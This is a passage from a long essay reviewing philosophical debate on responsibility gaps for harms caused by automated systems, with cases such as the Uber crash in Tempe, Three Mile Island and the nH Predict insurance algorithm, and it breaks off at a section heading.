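Kiener defends the idea with an observation by the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a parent has good reason to take her children to the beach today but cannot, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, which may be to take them tomorrow or at least apologise. Similarly, after the accident, the driver's reason to protect pedestrians becomes a reason to answer to the family. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver should do, not as a proof. Other philosophers disagree. David Shoemaker, for instance, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and he explicitly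 excludes the lorry driver.

With an AI system, many people may meet both conditions. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener considers both Carol and Dan answerable for the whole crash, because a person's answerability does not shrink when others are answerable too. Carol would not be answerable if she had instead designed a backup system that would have failed, but the car had crashed before the backup came into operation, because she would have contributed nothing to the crash.

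By this standard, many people are answerable to the baker: the developer who decided how to treat months without sales, the tester who chose a region without floods, the manager who set the three minutes per file and the officer who pressed the key. Kiener admits that this creates a dilemma, because holding everyone answerable is impractical but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. If forty people had contributed to the refusal and each gave the baker twenty minutes, he would spend more than thirteen hours listening to them. Kiener suggests that one might first approach those who contributed most, and that someone might volunteer to answer, which would spare the others without injustice.

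One objection is that blame is still missing. Kiener replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is both needed and absent. No human being is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, but nobody calls that a gap. He argues that once people reliably answer for the harm they contribute to, it is unclear what blame would add, unless their answers reveal that someone was at fault.

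This argument is convincing for the lorry driver but less so for an organisation, which can answer with very little effort. Kiener allows that when the facts are clear, the driver may need to say only that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. Those words mean a good deal from a man standing in front of the parents, but less from a bank that could print them on every refusal. The argument is also harder to apply when the answers reveal many small faults that together seem too slight for the harm, which is the kind of gap that Da Silva's definition captures.

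### An old problem with new machines

The length of the baker's list suggests that the trouble comes from the number of people, not the machine. Llorca Albareda argues in *Uncovering the gap* (2025) that the gap reduces to one of two older problems, depending on how we think of AI as an agent. One is the problem of many hands. The other arises if we stop looking for individuals and accept that a collective can be responsible. For the baker, that would mean either working out what each person at the bank and the software firm did or treating the bank itself as responsible.

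Santoni de Sio and Mecacci partly agree. They point out that bureaucracies and companies produced culpability gaps long before machines could learn. They think AI creates new versions of the problem, and that its technical obscurity makes it harder for anyone to meet the conditions for blame.

The handbook chapter distinguishes the problem of many hands from a responsibility gap. Its example is a ferry disaster that Da Silva also discusses. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was poorly designed. According to the chapter, several people were responsible, and the difficulty was knowing who was responsible for what and how much. A responsibility gap would require that nobody was responsible. For Da Silva, a shortage of blame is enough for a gap, so the two accounts agree about what happened on the ship but differ over what counts as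 a gap.

A case involving only one person is a better test of Llorca Albareda's claim. Suppose a woman writes a scoring program alone, tests it carefully, and uses it to lend her own money. It refuses the baker because of a flaw she could not reasonably have discovered. There are no other contributors to investigate and no organisation to hold responsible, but the reason for suspecting a gap is exactly the one Matthias gave. The problem of learning machines therefore does not always reduce to the problem of many hands. In practice it often will, because few people build such systems alone, and an investigator would usually be right to start with the list of contributors.

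### Gaps that may do little harm

Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable precautions. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that society accepts this and should accept the same from autonomous weapons if they reduce the total risk, keep the risk to each person as low as possible, and are built to the strictest standard of reliability that is technically feasible. On their view, the people harmed under these conditions will not have suffered an injustice, even when no one is at fault.

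Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they think this argument comes close to assuming what it should prove. Engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, but much of the dispute is about whether anyone can set such standards for AI, when several companies and users influence how a system behaves.

Peter Königs makes a more general case in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022). He has been scornful of the idea of gaps, but in this paper he grants that they may sometimes arise and asks why they would matter. He thinks the most serious worry is that people who cannot be blamed will have no reason to prevent harm. He answers that a gap can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. A negligent manufacturer, programmer or operator is still to blame, however autonomous the machine, so the incentive to take care remains.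 A bank that skipped its trial could not use a gap as an excuse.

This is a good answer to the fear that gaps will make people careless, but it does not cover how much people use a machine once they have been careful. Suppose that after every reasonable precaution, a scoring system still ruins one applicant in 10,000, each time through a different unforeseeable flaw. A bank that uses it for 10,000 decisions will ruin one person, and an industry that uses it for a million will ruin a hundred. Blame gives neither of them a reason to use it less. But if officers would have ruined two applicants in 10,000, the industry has prevented a hundred cases of ruin, and it would be odd to want blame to discourage that. Whether the system makes fewer errors than the officers matters more here than whether anyone is culpable.

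Huzeyfe Demirtas defends a similar position, most recently in a 2025 article, arguing that the gap is neither new nor troubling. In an earlier version of the argument, a soldier takes every reasonable precaution before shooting an arrow into a war zone, but it kills the wrong person. She is not responsible for the death, and Demirtas sees no reason to judge differently if she had sent an AI system.

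Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies mainly to Königs. He argues that it is incoherent to accept that responsibility gaps exist and be indifferent to them. A gap is by definition the absence of something good, he says, just as a calamity by definition bothers someone. He adds that people would feel no need to redirect blame, or to justify not redirecting it, unless something had gone wrong.

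The argument from definitions achieves little, because Königs anticipated it. He wrote that if a gap must be a problem by definition, he would simply say that there are no gaps. Both men could describe the case of the careful bank and the ruined baker in the same way and still disagree about whether to call it a gap.

Champagne's more substantial point, made in reply to Königs's call for engineers to do more to foresee and limit harm, is that nobody can foresee what a truly autonomous machine will do. He also rejects Demirtas's comparison with an arrow, because an arrow kills the wrong person only if something goes wrong, whereas an autonomous machine might do so while working exactly as intended. He prefers a comparison with the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit* that fires cartoon cowboys who decide for themselves where to go, and he asks whether we would give such guns to the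 police.

The comparison seems to help his opponents. A police officer who fired bullets that he knew would choose their own targets would be an obvious person to blame. Champagne says that people can refrain from releasing autonomous machines, or can demand that those who release them agree in advance to answer for the results. A person decides whether to release a machine, and the decision to release it becomes more questionable as the machine's autonomy increases. His argument also has little to do with the bank, because he says that only autonomy in a strict sense, resembling free will, produces a gap, and a scoring system lacks that kind of autonomy.

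### Sparing people blame

Danaher warned of a retribution gap in 2016 but later argued that some gaps are welcome. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) concerns decisions in which every option wrongs someone. For example, two patients with equal claims may need a hospital's only ventilator. Whoever chooses between them may feel guilty for years, and the family of the patient who dies may blame her, although she could not have avoided wronging one of them. People have always tried to pass such choices to others, who then carry the burden. A machine can make the choice without suffering for it, so Danaher thinks delegating it may sometimes be worth the loss of responsibility.

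Most loan decisions are not tragic in this sense, because a bank can lend to two sound businesses at once. But suppose the government sets up a £100,000 relief fund after the flood, and the baker and a pharmacist each need all of it to survive. If their claims really are equal, the official in charge may reasonably be glad to let a machine choose.

But a choice can look tragic only because of an earlier decision. Somebody set the fund at £100,000, and with £200,000 nobody would have had to choose. If the machine draws all the attention, that person may escape scrutiny. A machine can also bring relief to people who do not deserve it. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, far more people cheated when they could leave the method to a machine, and some of them presumably felt better for it. If two claims are exactly equal, a lottery would spare the official just as well. A machine that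 ranks the applicants must use criteria that somebody chose, and the baker could fairly ask that person to defend them.

### Looking for control instead of blame

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that there are no responsibility gaps. Either a harm was blameless, in which case nobody should expect a culprit, or the designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for it. They think the concept distracts from the real danger, a control gap, which exists when a machine has too little control over its own behaviour to keep the risk morally acceptable. Their standard is guidance control, a term from the philosophy of free will for the ability to recognise reasons and act on them.

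On this view, the bank's system has a control gap because it cannot respond to a flood, which is a good reason to disregard six months without sales. The gap existed before the baker applied, and the bank could have looked for it by submitting 200 pairs of invented applications, identical except that one in each pair included evidence of a flood. Equal scores within each pair would have shown that flood evidence did not affect the system's scores, although it should have. No comparable test can detect a responsibility gap before a system has harmed anyone.

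This makes control gaps useful to a bank that wants to prevent the next mistake, and less useful to a baker who has already lost his lease. He can use the idea to understand what was wrong with the system, but he also wants to know whether anyone should have fixed it. Even a system with an acceptable level of risk will be wrong about someone, who may want to know why he should bear the loss.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A control misalignment occurs when control is not distributed as it should be. The officer with three minutes per file seems a good example of misalignment, because she has the authority to override the score but her manager controls whether she can use it. Giving her more time,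 or taking the decision away from her, might correct this whether or not anyone was to blame for the baker's refusal.

The new terms describe many practical failures better than the old one did, but they hardly cover the case that troubled Matthias, in which investigators know everything everyone did and still find nobody to blame. This omission doesn't matter if the case is harmless, as Hindriks and Veluwenkamp held, but anyone who disagrees will want to keep the old concept as well.

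### Holding the beneficiary responsible

The baker might think that the people who profited from the machine should answer for its errors, whether or not they could have foreseen them. Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, turns this idea into a rule for cases in which nobody seems to be responsible. Responsibility should fall primarily on those who intentionally and voluntarily used their control in a way that led to the present lack of control, and who expected to benefit personally from doing so. Gong claims that, in theory, every responsibility gap involves at least one such person, so the rule could always close it.

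The rule fits the bank case well. The directors controlled lending when officers decided each case, gave up that control by installing the system, and expected higher profits and perhaps larger bonuses. The officer did not choose the system and gained little from it, so the rule does not apply to her. The rule also matches the complaint that the bank kept the savings while the baker bore the loss.

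Matthias's cancer program suggests a case in which the public benefits. Suppose patients of a rural health service wait six months for someone elsewhere to read their biopsies, and a university offers the service such a program for free. An official at the health service tests it carefully and adopts it. A flaw nobody could have foreseen then causes it to report cancer in a healthy woman, and she has an operation she did not need.

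The official meets the condition about control, but her salary is the same whatever she decides, and she expected the benefit to go to patients. One could say she hoped for promotion or the satisfaction of doing her job well. But if that counts as a personal benefit, almost anyone who acts for a reason expects one, and the second condition excludes hardly anyone. The same difficulty arises with the university's researchers.

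Suppose the service offered the patient a choice, and she agreed to let the program read her biopsy because she did not want to wait six months. She voluntarily gave up a human reading and expected to gain from it, so under Gong's rule she appears to be primarily responsible for her own unnecessary operation, which is a disturbing result. Gong could avoid this by counting only people who gain by putting others at risk, but then nobody in the example qualifies and the responsibility gap remains.

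The rule therefore suits private companies better than public services, which is a serious limit when so many of the decisions at issue concern benefits and treatment. It is also a recommendation about where to place responsibility. The bank's directors may have good reason to accept it, but expecting a bonus does not make them culpable for a flaw they could not have known about.

### What the disagreements are about

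More evidence would settle some of these disputes. According to Königs and the handbook chapter, harms will usually trace back to someone who was careless or ran a foreseeable risk, while Matthias expected learning machines to produce many harms with no such person behind them. If investigators studied a hundred serious harms from automated decisions and found a culpable person behind 98 of them, philosophers could still argue about the other two, but a regulator would have little reason to. Research could also test whether people take less care when they expect to have an excuse, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear, and whether the kind of answer Kiener describes satisfies victims.

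Other disputes depend on what "responsible" means. Oimann and Tollon trace many of them to a disagreement dating to the philosopher Peter Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*. On one view, facts about a person, such as what she knew and controlled, settle whether she is responsible, and others should hold her responsible only if she is. On the view that many readers find in Strawson, practices such as resentment and praise come first, and being responsible means being a fitting target of them.

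Oimann and Tollon classify Sparrow, Himmelreich, Danaher and Kraaijeveld as starting from facts about the person, because they rely on capacities such as control and autonomy, and Tigard as starting from practices. They found no author who starts from practices and also believes in gaps. This makes sense, because someone who thinks people's practices determine who is responsible can expect those practices to adapt when a new kind of harm appears, but someone who starts from control cannot close a gap by changing how people react.

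Toddlers would not become responsible if most people began to blame them, so those who start from practices need to say when blame is fitting. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people are willing to blame robots, and both views have to account for this. Those who agree with Tigard have to explain why it does not make robots responsible, or else accept that to some extent it does. Those who agree with Sparrow can call this blame a mistake, but then have to explain why so many people make it.

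The distinction is only a rough way to sort the authors, because Oimann and Tollon had to infer most of the authors' assumptions from their wording. It also doesn't account for some disputes. Sparrow and Himmelreich both start from control but disagree about whether a commander has enough of it. Königs and Champagne differ mostly over the word "gap".

The remaining disagreement is about what people owe to victims. Suppose everyone accepts that the bank was careful, that nobody is culpable, and that the baker has lost his lease. The handbook chapter argues that blame has two main purposes, to prevent further harm and to affirm the victim's dignity, and that there are other ways to achieve both. A programmer can correct a system even if nobody should be punished, and a funeral honours a dead soldier whether or not there is a culprit. Similarly, the bank could correct how its system treats closures,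 explain the refusal to the baker, reconsider his application and pay for what he lost. He could then ask for little more except that somebody feel guilty, and nobody has done anything to feel guilty about. But he would have a serious complaint against the bank if it did none of these things, even though nobody was to blame for the original mistake.

A death is harder to address, because no correction or payment can restore what the family has lost. Kiener thinks that those who contributed to it, even if blameless, must answer to the family and acknowledge their part. Sparrow wants more in war, where he thinks someone must be responsible for each death.

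## Who is blamed in practice

Philosophers can leave open whether anyone is responsible for a harm, but employers, prosecutors and newspapers usually find somebody to blame. In the baker's case they would probably blame the loan officer, since her name is on the refusal. Blame is often unfair in practice because it doesn't go to the people who had control over what happened.

### The moral crumple zone

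Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame, despite having had limited control over the system. The operator protects the technology from blame, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. This can happen without anyone intending it.

Her first example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not directly show how much water was left, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily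 on human error. A presidential commission later found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But they were acting on misleading information from a control room that other people had designed, so it is doubtful that they meet the knowledge condition. The plant's managers had known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging and had chosen not to shut down the reactor, but news coverage concentrated on the operators.

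### The death in Tempe

Elish's article opens with a more recent case. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental system, was driving itself. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was at the wheel to monitor the road and the system and to take over in an emergency.

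The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The driver looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist |
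| 1.2 seconds | The system determines that a collision is imminent but does not brake hard |
| About 1 second | The driver looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | The driver begins to steer left |
| Impact | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles per hour |

The system tracked Herzberg until the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. By the time it registered the danger, it could no longer avoid hitting her within the braking limits Uber had set. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, and to rely on the driver instead. Uber had also set the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever its system was driving. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 70 feet from Herzberg, and even an alert driver who first noticed her then could have done very little.

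Vasquez, however, was supposed to be watching the whole time, and her phone records showed she was streaming a television programme. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. She therefore had much more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, and she knew, or should have known, that looking away was dangerous.

Uber also had a great deal of control. The NTSB described long periods of distraction as typical of automation complacency, and found that the company had not done enough to prevent that complacency. A camera in the car recorded the driver, but Uber rarely checked the recordings. According to Fortune (2019), the company had cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, while General Motors' self-driving affiliate, Cruise, still used two. Uber's test unit had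 no formal safety plan. The company later told investigators that its new software would have identified Herzberg and begun to brake more than four seconds before the impact.

Removing the second person may have mattered a lot. If one person watching an automated car is distracted 10% of the time, adding a second who is distracted just as often, but independently, cuts the time when nobody is watching to 1%. In a real car the two might distract each other, which would reduce the benefit. Vasquez could have prevented this crash by looking up, but Uber could still have made all such crashes less likely by keeping a second person in the car.

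The NTSB gave the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors. The others were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits for damages. But readers could easily take the order, with the driver first and the company second, as a ranking of guilt.

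The criminal law treated Uber and its driver, Vasquez, even more differently, and only Vasquez was convicted. In March 2019, the county prosecutor who reviewed the case found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

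Tempe is a less clear example of a moral crumple zone than Three Mile Island, because Vasquez deserved some blame. Elish's term is most useful here for describing how Vasquez also absorbed blame that belonged to others. A driver who had been watching television was an obvious defendant for prosecutors, and the managers who had left her alone in the car faced no charges.

A crumple zone also requires a person near the machine who can be blamed when it fails. Walther, a visiting scholar at Wharton, recounts that after a Zoox taxi with no safety driver was in a minor crash in Las Vegas in April 2025, the company recalled the software on 270 vehicles and suspended operations. One minor crash is not comparable to a death, and regulators may have become stricter since 2018, but it is at least harder for a company to blame human error when the car has no driver.

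### Accountability sinks

Sometimes the person nearest the machine takes no lasting blame, and complaints have no effect. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies, a former investment bank analyst, calls the arrangement that produces this an accountability sink. An organisation hands a decision to a rule, a procedure or a computer system, and the people who deal with the public have no power to change the result. A passenger bumped from a flight can shout at the gate agent, but the agent did not make the airline's policy, and whoever did never hears the complaint.

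Davies describes how 440 ground squirrels arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1999 without the right papers. Staff of the airline KLM shredded them on the instructions of the Dutch agriculture ministry. KLM said afterwards that its staff had acted correctly in a formal sense, but that the order had been unethical. Presumably no official at the ministry had decided to shred 440 squirrels. Somebody had written a general rule about animals without papers, and the rule left the staff no good alternative.

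For Davies, the important feature of an accountability sink is that it breaks the connection between the people a decision affects and the people who could change it. This spares somebody embarrassment, but it also deprives the organisation of the information it needs to correct its mistakes. This happened in Robodebt, where the tribunal's rulings against averaged debts did not change how the department calculated them.

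A fixed rule does not have to be a sink. A bank officer with complete discretion might approve her cousin's loan or refuse a customer she disliked, and a rule she cannot bend protects applicants from both. The bank creates a sink when it gives the baker no way to challenge the rule itself. It could keep the scoring system and avoid a sink by requiring somebody with the authority to change the system to read a sample of complaints every month.

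The loan officer could be part of a sink at one time and a crumple zone at another. On an ordinary day, she tells applicants that the system declined them, and their anger goes no further than her. If a newspaper reports on the baker's case, the bank may point out that she approved the refusal. Some writers on medicine fear that clinicians could become "liability sinks" in a similar way when an AI system makes a recommendation and a doctor signs off on it.

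### "The machine decided" and "a person decided"

Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, argues that institutions choose between these two accounts, the crumple zone and the autonomous system, according to which one protects them. She says they claim the system acted on its own when it helps to have no human author, and that a person in the loop made the decision when it helps to have one.

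Her example of the first account is a 2024 case against Air Canada, whose chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after booking, which the airline's policy did not allow. When he sought the money, Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible. For the second account, she cites Workday, which faces a lawsuit over its software for screening job applicants and argues in its defense that employers make the hiring decisions.

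These examples show that companies give both accounts, but not that any one institution switches between them, because each account came from a different company. Workday is also a supplier, and a supplier may be right to say that its customer made the decision. Better evidence would be a single institution that gave both accounts of the same decision to different audiences. The bank would be doing this if it told the baker that the system had refused him and told its regulator that an officer approved every refusal.

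Montgomery's stronger point is that a log will show that a person approved a recommendation, but not whether approval was the only practical choice. Many approvals taken together could still give an investigator some evidence. If the loan officer handles 20 files a day for 220 days a year and never overrides the system, she approves 8,800 recommendations in two years. If the system gets 4% of applications wrong, about 350 of those recommendations were errors. The bank would find it hard to maintain that she had been making the decisions.

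### Blame in experiments

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments, with 1,801 participants, that did not support the common expectation that people will blame the machine when they can. In all four, participants read that two members of a bank's lending team processed loan applications together, and that an investigation had found the team responsible for a mistake. Participants did not learn which member had caused it. In some versions the participant was one of the two, and in others the participant judged an employee from outside. The second team member was either an AI system or another person.

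Participants then used sliders to divide responsibility between the two team members. A score of 100 meant that the participant or the employee was fully responsible, and 50 meant an even split. The last column gives the effect size in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers varied.

| Participants in the study | Mistake | Who judged | Score when paired with an AI | Score when paired with a person | Effect size |
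|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Discrimination | Team member | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 602 | Falsified client finances | Observer | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| Same study | Filing error | Observer | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 296 | Unaffordable loans | Team member | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 601 | Discrimination | Observer | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| Same study | Discrimination | Team member | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

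In every comparison, participants assigned the human more responsibility when the partner was an AI, and the seriousness of the mistake made no clear difference. The researchers attribute this to people thinking that an AI has less freedom to choose. In the second study, participants rated the human as considerably more autonomous than the AI, and those ratings statistically accounted for about 5 of the average 12 points of difference. Beliefs about whether the AI had a mind did not explain the result.

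In the first study, people paired with an AI gave themselves more of the responsibility than people paired with a colleague did, but still slightly less than half. The researchers had not registered their plans in advance, and participants were judging a story in which they had nothing at stake. Participants divided responsibility using sliders with only two ends, so they could not blame the bank that had set up the team or the firm that had built the AI. The experiments are good evidence that people don't simply blame the machine, but cannot show whether the human takes blame that the institution deserves.

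Research on cars is closer to the Tempe case. In experiments that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020, participants judged fatal crashes in which one driver controlled the car and a second could override the first. Either driver could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, as when the car failed to stop and the person failed to intervene, participants blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore react too weakly to faults in automated cars.

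Niek Beckers and colleagues found in 2022 that people mainly blamed the driver of a partly automated car for a crash, even though they recognised that the automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid. This is worrying for anyone who has an override they cannot really use. If the loan officer has three minutes per file, her authority to reject a score gives her little control, but others can still cite it to say that she could have stopped the mistake.

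Other experiments suggest that delegation protects people from blame. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher reported in 2012 on a game in which one player could divide money fairly or unfairly among a group, or let a second player decide. Those who lost out could then pay to punish the others. They punished first players who chose the unfair division themselves, but when the second player chose it, they mostly punished the second player. In a later laboratory experiment, Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl found that people avoided punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person.

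These findings seem to conflict with those of Nyilasy and colleagues, but the human in the delegation experiments chose to pass a decision on, while the human in the lending experiments worked beside the machine and had not chosen the arrangement. Together, the results suggest that when a bank's director delegates lending to a system that an officer supervises, the director may escape blame while the officer gets more of it. Elish described this pattern, but these experiments did not include all three parties, so this is a guess about how the two effects combine.

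People who work with an AI may also shift blame onto it. Some managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues did so when the AI was labeled an employee instead of a tool. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* repeats an anecdote about colleagues who would say that "Kevin", an AI system, had made a mistake. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human colleague, not different labels for an AI, so both findings can be true. A name and a job title may make an AI system easier to blame, while a person may still get more of the blame when working with it than when working with a human colleague.

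### Business leaders do not agree who answers

An organisation could avoid some of this by deciding in advance who answers for an AI system's mistakes, but business leaders disagree about who that should be. Wharton Human-AI Research and the consulting firm GBK Collective asked more than 1,000 of them for Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026). According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, about a quarter chose the employee using the AI, and similar shares chose that employee's manager and the company's risk team. Around 10% chose the vendor, and about as many were unsure.

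On those figures, two leaders picked at random would name the same party only about one time in five. Few of the leaders can have named the executives who decided to adopt the system, although those executives often have the most control over how staff use it. The leaders gave opinions about who should be held responsible, so the survey does not show whom their companies actually discipline. But if a company has not decided who is responsible, its employees cannot know in advance whether they will be blamed for a mistake.

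Many companies seem not to have considered who is responsible. Jeremy Korst of GBK Collective, a co-author of the study, told Bloomberg that when he asks senior leaders, they most often reply that they have never thought about it (Báo Hà Tĩnh, *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*). According to the same article, 48% of the managers surveyed let AI do work but require a person's approval before it takes effect, 35% use it only for suggestions or drafts and leave the final decision to a person, and 17% let it act autonomously, with monitoring or spot checks. In most cases, then, others could blame a person close to the decision, whether or not she has the time and information to catch an error.

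Entrepreneur describes a case in which an employee at a large American retailer used AI to automate emails to customers, and a mistake in the employee's instructions led it to send false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. The example comes from a vice president at Teramind, which sells software for monitoring employees and so has an interest in treating such incidents as employees' mistakes. The system was sending about 50 messages a minute, too many for anyone to read, but a rule that it must pause after the first 100 for someone to check a sample could have spared almost all of those customers. If the retailer had no such rule, the people who let the system email customers without one had at least as much control over the damage as the employee, who is an obvious person to blame.

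## Whether human review closes the gap

Institutions usually respond to worries about a machine by promising that a person will check its output. This review is supposed to catch errors and make someone responsible for the decision, but it can do one without the other. A reviewer who catches nine errors in ten may have a good excuse for missing the tenth, which can leave no one responsible for it. A loan officer who signs every refusal catches no errors, even though the officer's name is on the file.

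Matthias discusses human review briefly, in a footnote to his example of a program that looks for lung cancer. An expert could verify every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but he calls this a "trivial solution" and rejects it because if every machine could have an expert to control it, nobody would need the machine.

But people can often check an answer much faster than they could find it. In the Swedish screening trial, expert radiologists using the software found more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Even a review that took as long as the officer's own decision could be worth paying for. On the earlier figures, if the review cost £50 and caught nine in ten errors, the average cost would be £90 per application, compared with £250 for the officer alone.

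Matthias's remark has more force when a decision is as hard to check as to make. To check the system's decision about the baker, a reviewer has to read his letter, look at his accounts from before the flood and judge whether his customers will come back. That is most of the work of deciding the loan, and a reviewer who does less is trusting the system. Deciding whether a patient is ready to leave a nursing home is similar, and an American insurer is now in court over whether a person or a machine makes that decision.

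### nH Predict

Medicare is the American public health insurance for people over 65 and some people with disabilities. Many members get it through private plans, called Medicare Advantage, which pay for a nursing home stay after hospital if the patient needs skilled care every day. A care coordinator enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities into a program called nH Predict, which compares the patient with six million earlier patients and estimates a discharge date. Its maker, naviHealth, manages this care for several insurers. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest of them, bought naviHealth in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's).

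Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news site, investigated the program in 2023 in a series that The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces. One of their cases is Dolores Millam, who broke her leg in the summer of 2020 and entered a Wisconsin nursing home on 3 August. Her doctor had told her to keep off the leg for at least six weeks. The algorithm used by her insurer, UnitedHealthcare, estimated a stay of 15 days. The insurer stopped paying a couple of days after that, while staff were still moving her with a mechanical lift.

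Millam's daughter appealed twice and lost both times, the second before an outside organisation that reviews Medicare denials. Millam stayed for nearly three months and left with a bill of almost $40,000. In late November a judge found that the insurer had given no good reason to stop paying, and ruled that her treatment should be covered in full. The outside organisation's mistake shows that human reviewers can make wrong decisions even without relying on a machine.

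The coordinators are the staff closest to the patients. According to internal documents that STAT obtained, naviHealth told them in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. In 2023 it cut the target to less than 1%. The target applied to each coordinator's patients as a group. If the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, the 2023 target required their stays to total fewer than 101 days.

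One coordinator had 27 patients, and 40 in a busy week. If the algorithm allots 17 days to each of 27 patients, 459 in all, a 3% target leaves almost 14 extra days to share among them. A 1% target leaves fewer than five, which one case of pneumonia could use up.

Patients who leave early can offset those who stay late, but even if the estimates are right on average, chance alone would often make a coordinator miss the target. Suppose patients' real needs differ from the estimates with a standard deviation of eight days, an invented figure. The total for 27 patients would then have a standard deviation of about 42 days, and a coordinator who gave every patient exactly the care she needed would miss the 1% target about 46% of the time. Chance matters less over more patients, but STAT describes a presentation that tracked coordinators against the target monthly.

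Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, told STAT that naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing goals, including this one, and for late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload. The company replied that the target was one of several measures, that it did not apply to any individual patient's care, and that nobody's evaluation depended on it alone.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) maintains that physicians decide. A coordinator may approve further care but may not deny it. If she cannot tell whether a patient still qualifies, she refers the case to a medical director, a licensed physician who reviews it individually under Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use nH Predict to plan for discharge and to help decide when to review each case. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of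 Predictive Software That Limits Care* had earlier quoted naviHealth as saying that its predictions "are estimates only".

This arrangement is careful on paper because a coordinator alone can continue payment, but only a physician can stop it. The company employs about 1,500 coordinators for continuing stays and about 122 medical directors. Whether it protects patients depends on how thoroughly the physicians examine the cases that reach them, and STAT's evidence on this is troubling but limited.

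In 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, a naviHealth medical director cited the algorithm's estimate of 16.6 days in asserting that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, no longer qualified for care. Her insurer, a different company, stopped paying on the 17th day, although she could not dress or go to the bathroom without help. A judge later called that decision "at best, speculative". In 2021, coordinators complained that a physician kept overturning their recommendations to continue care. A supervisor answered that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The company said it was unaware of such complaints and that it trains its physicians to read every document in a case.

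These accounts cannot show how often physicians deferred to the estimate. Several former employees also found the algorithm useful and thought the problem was how managers applied it.

### The lawsuit

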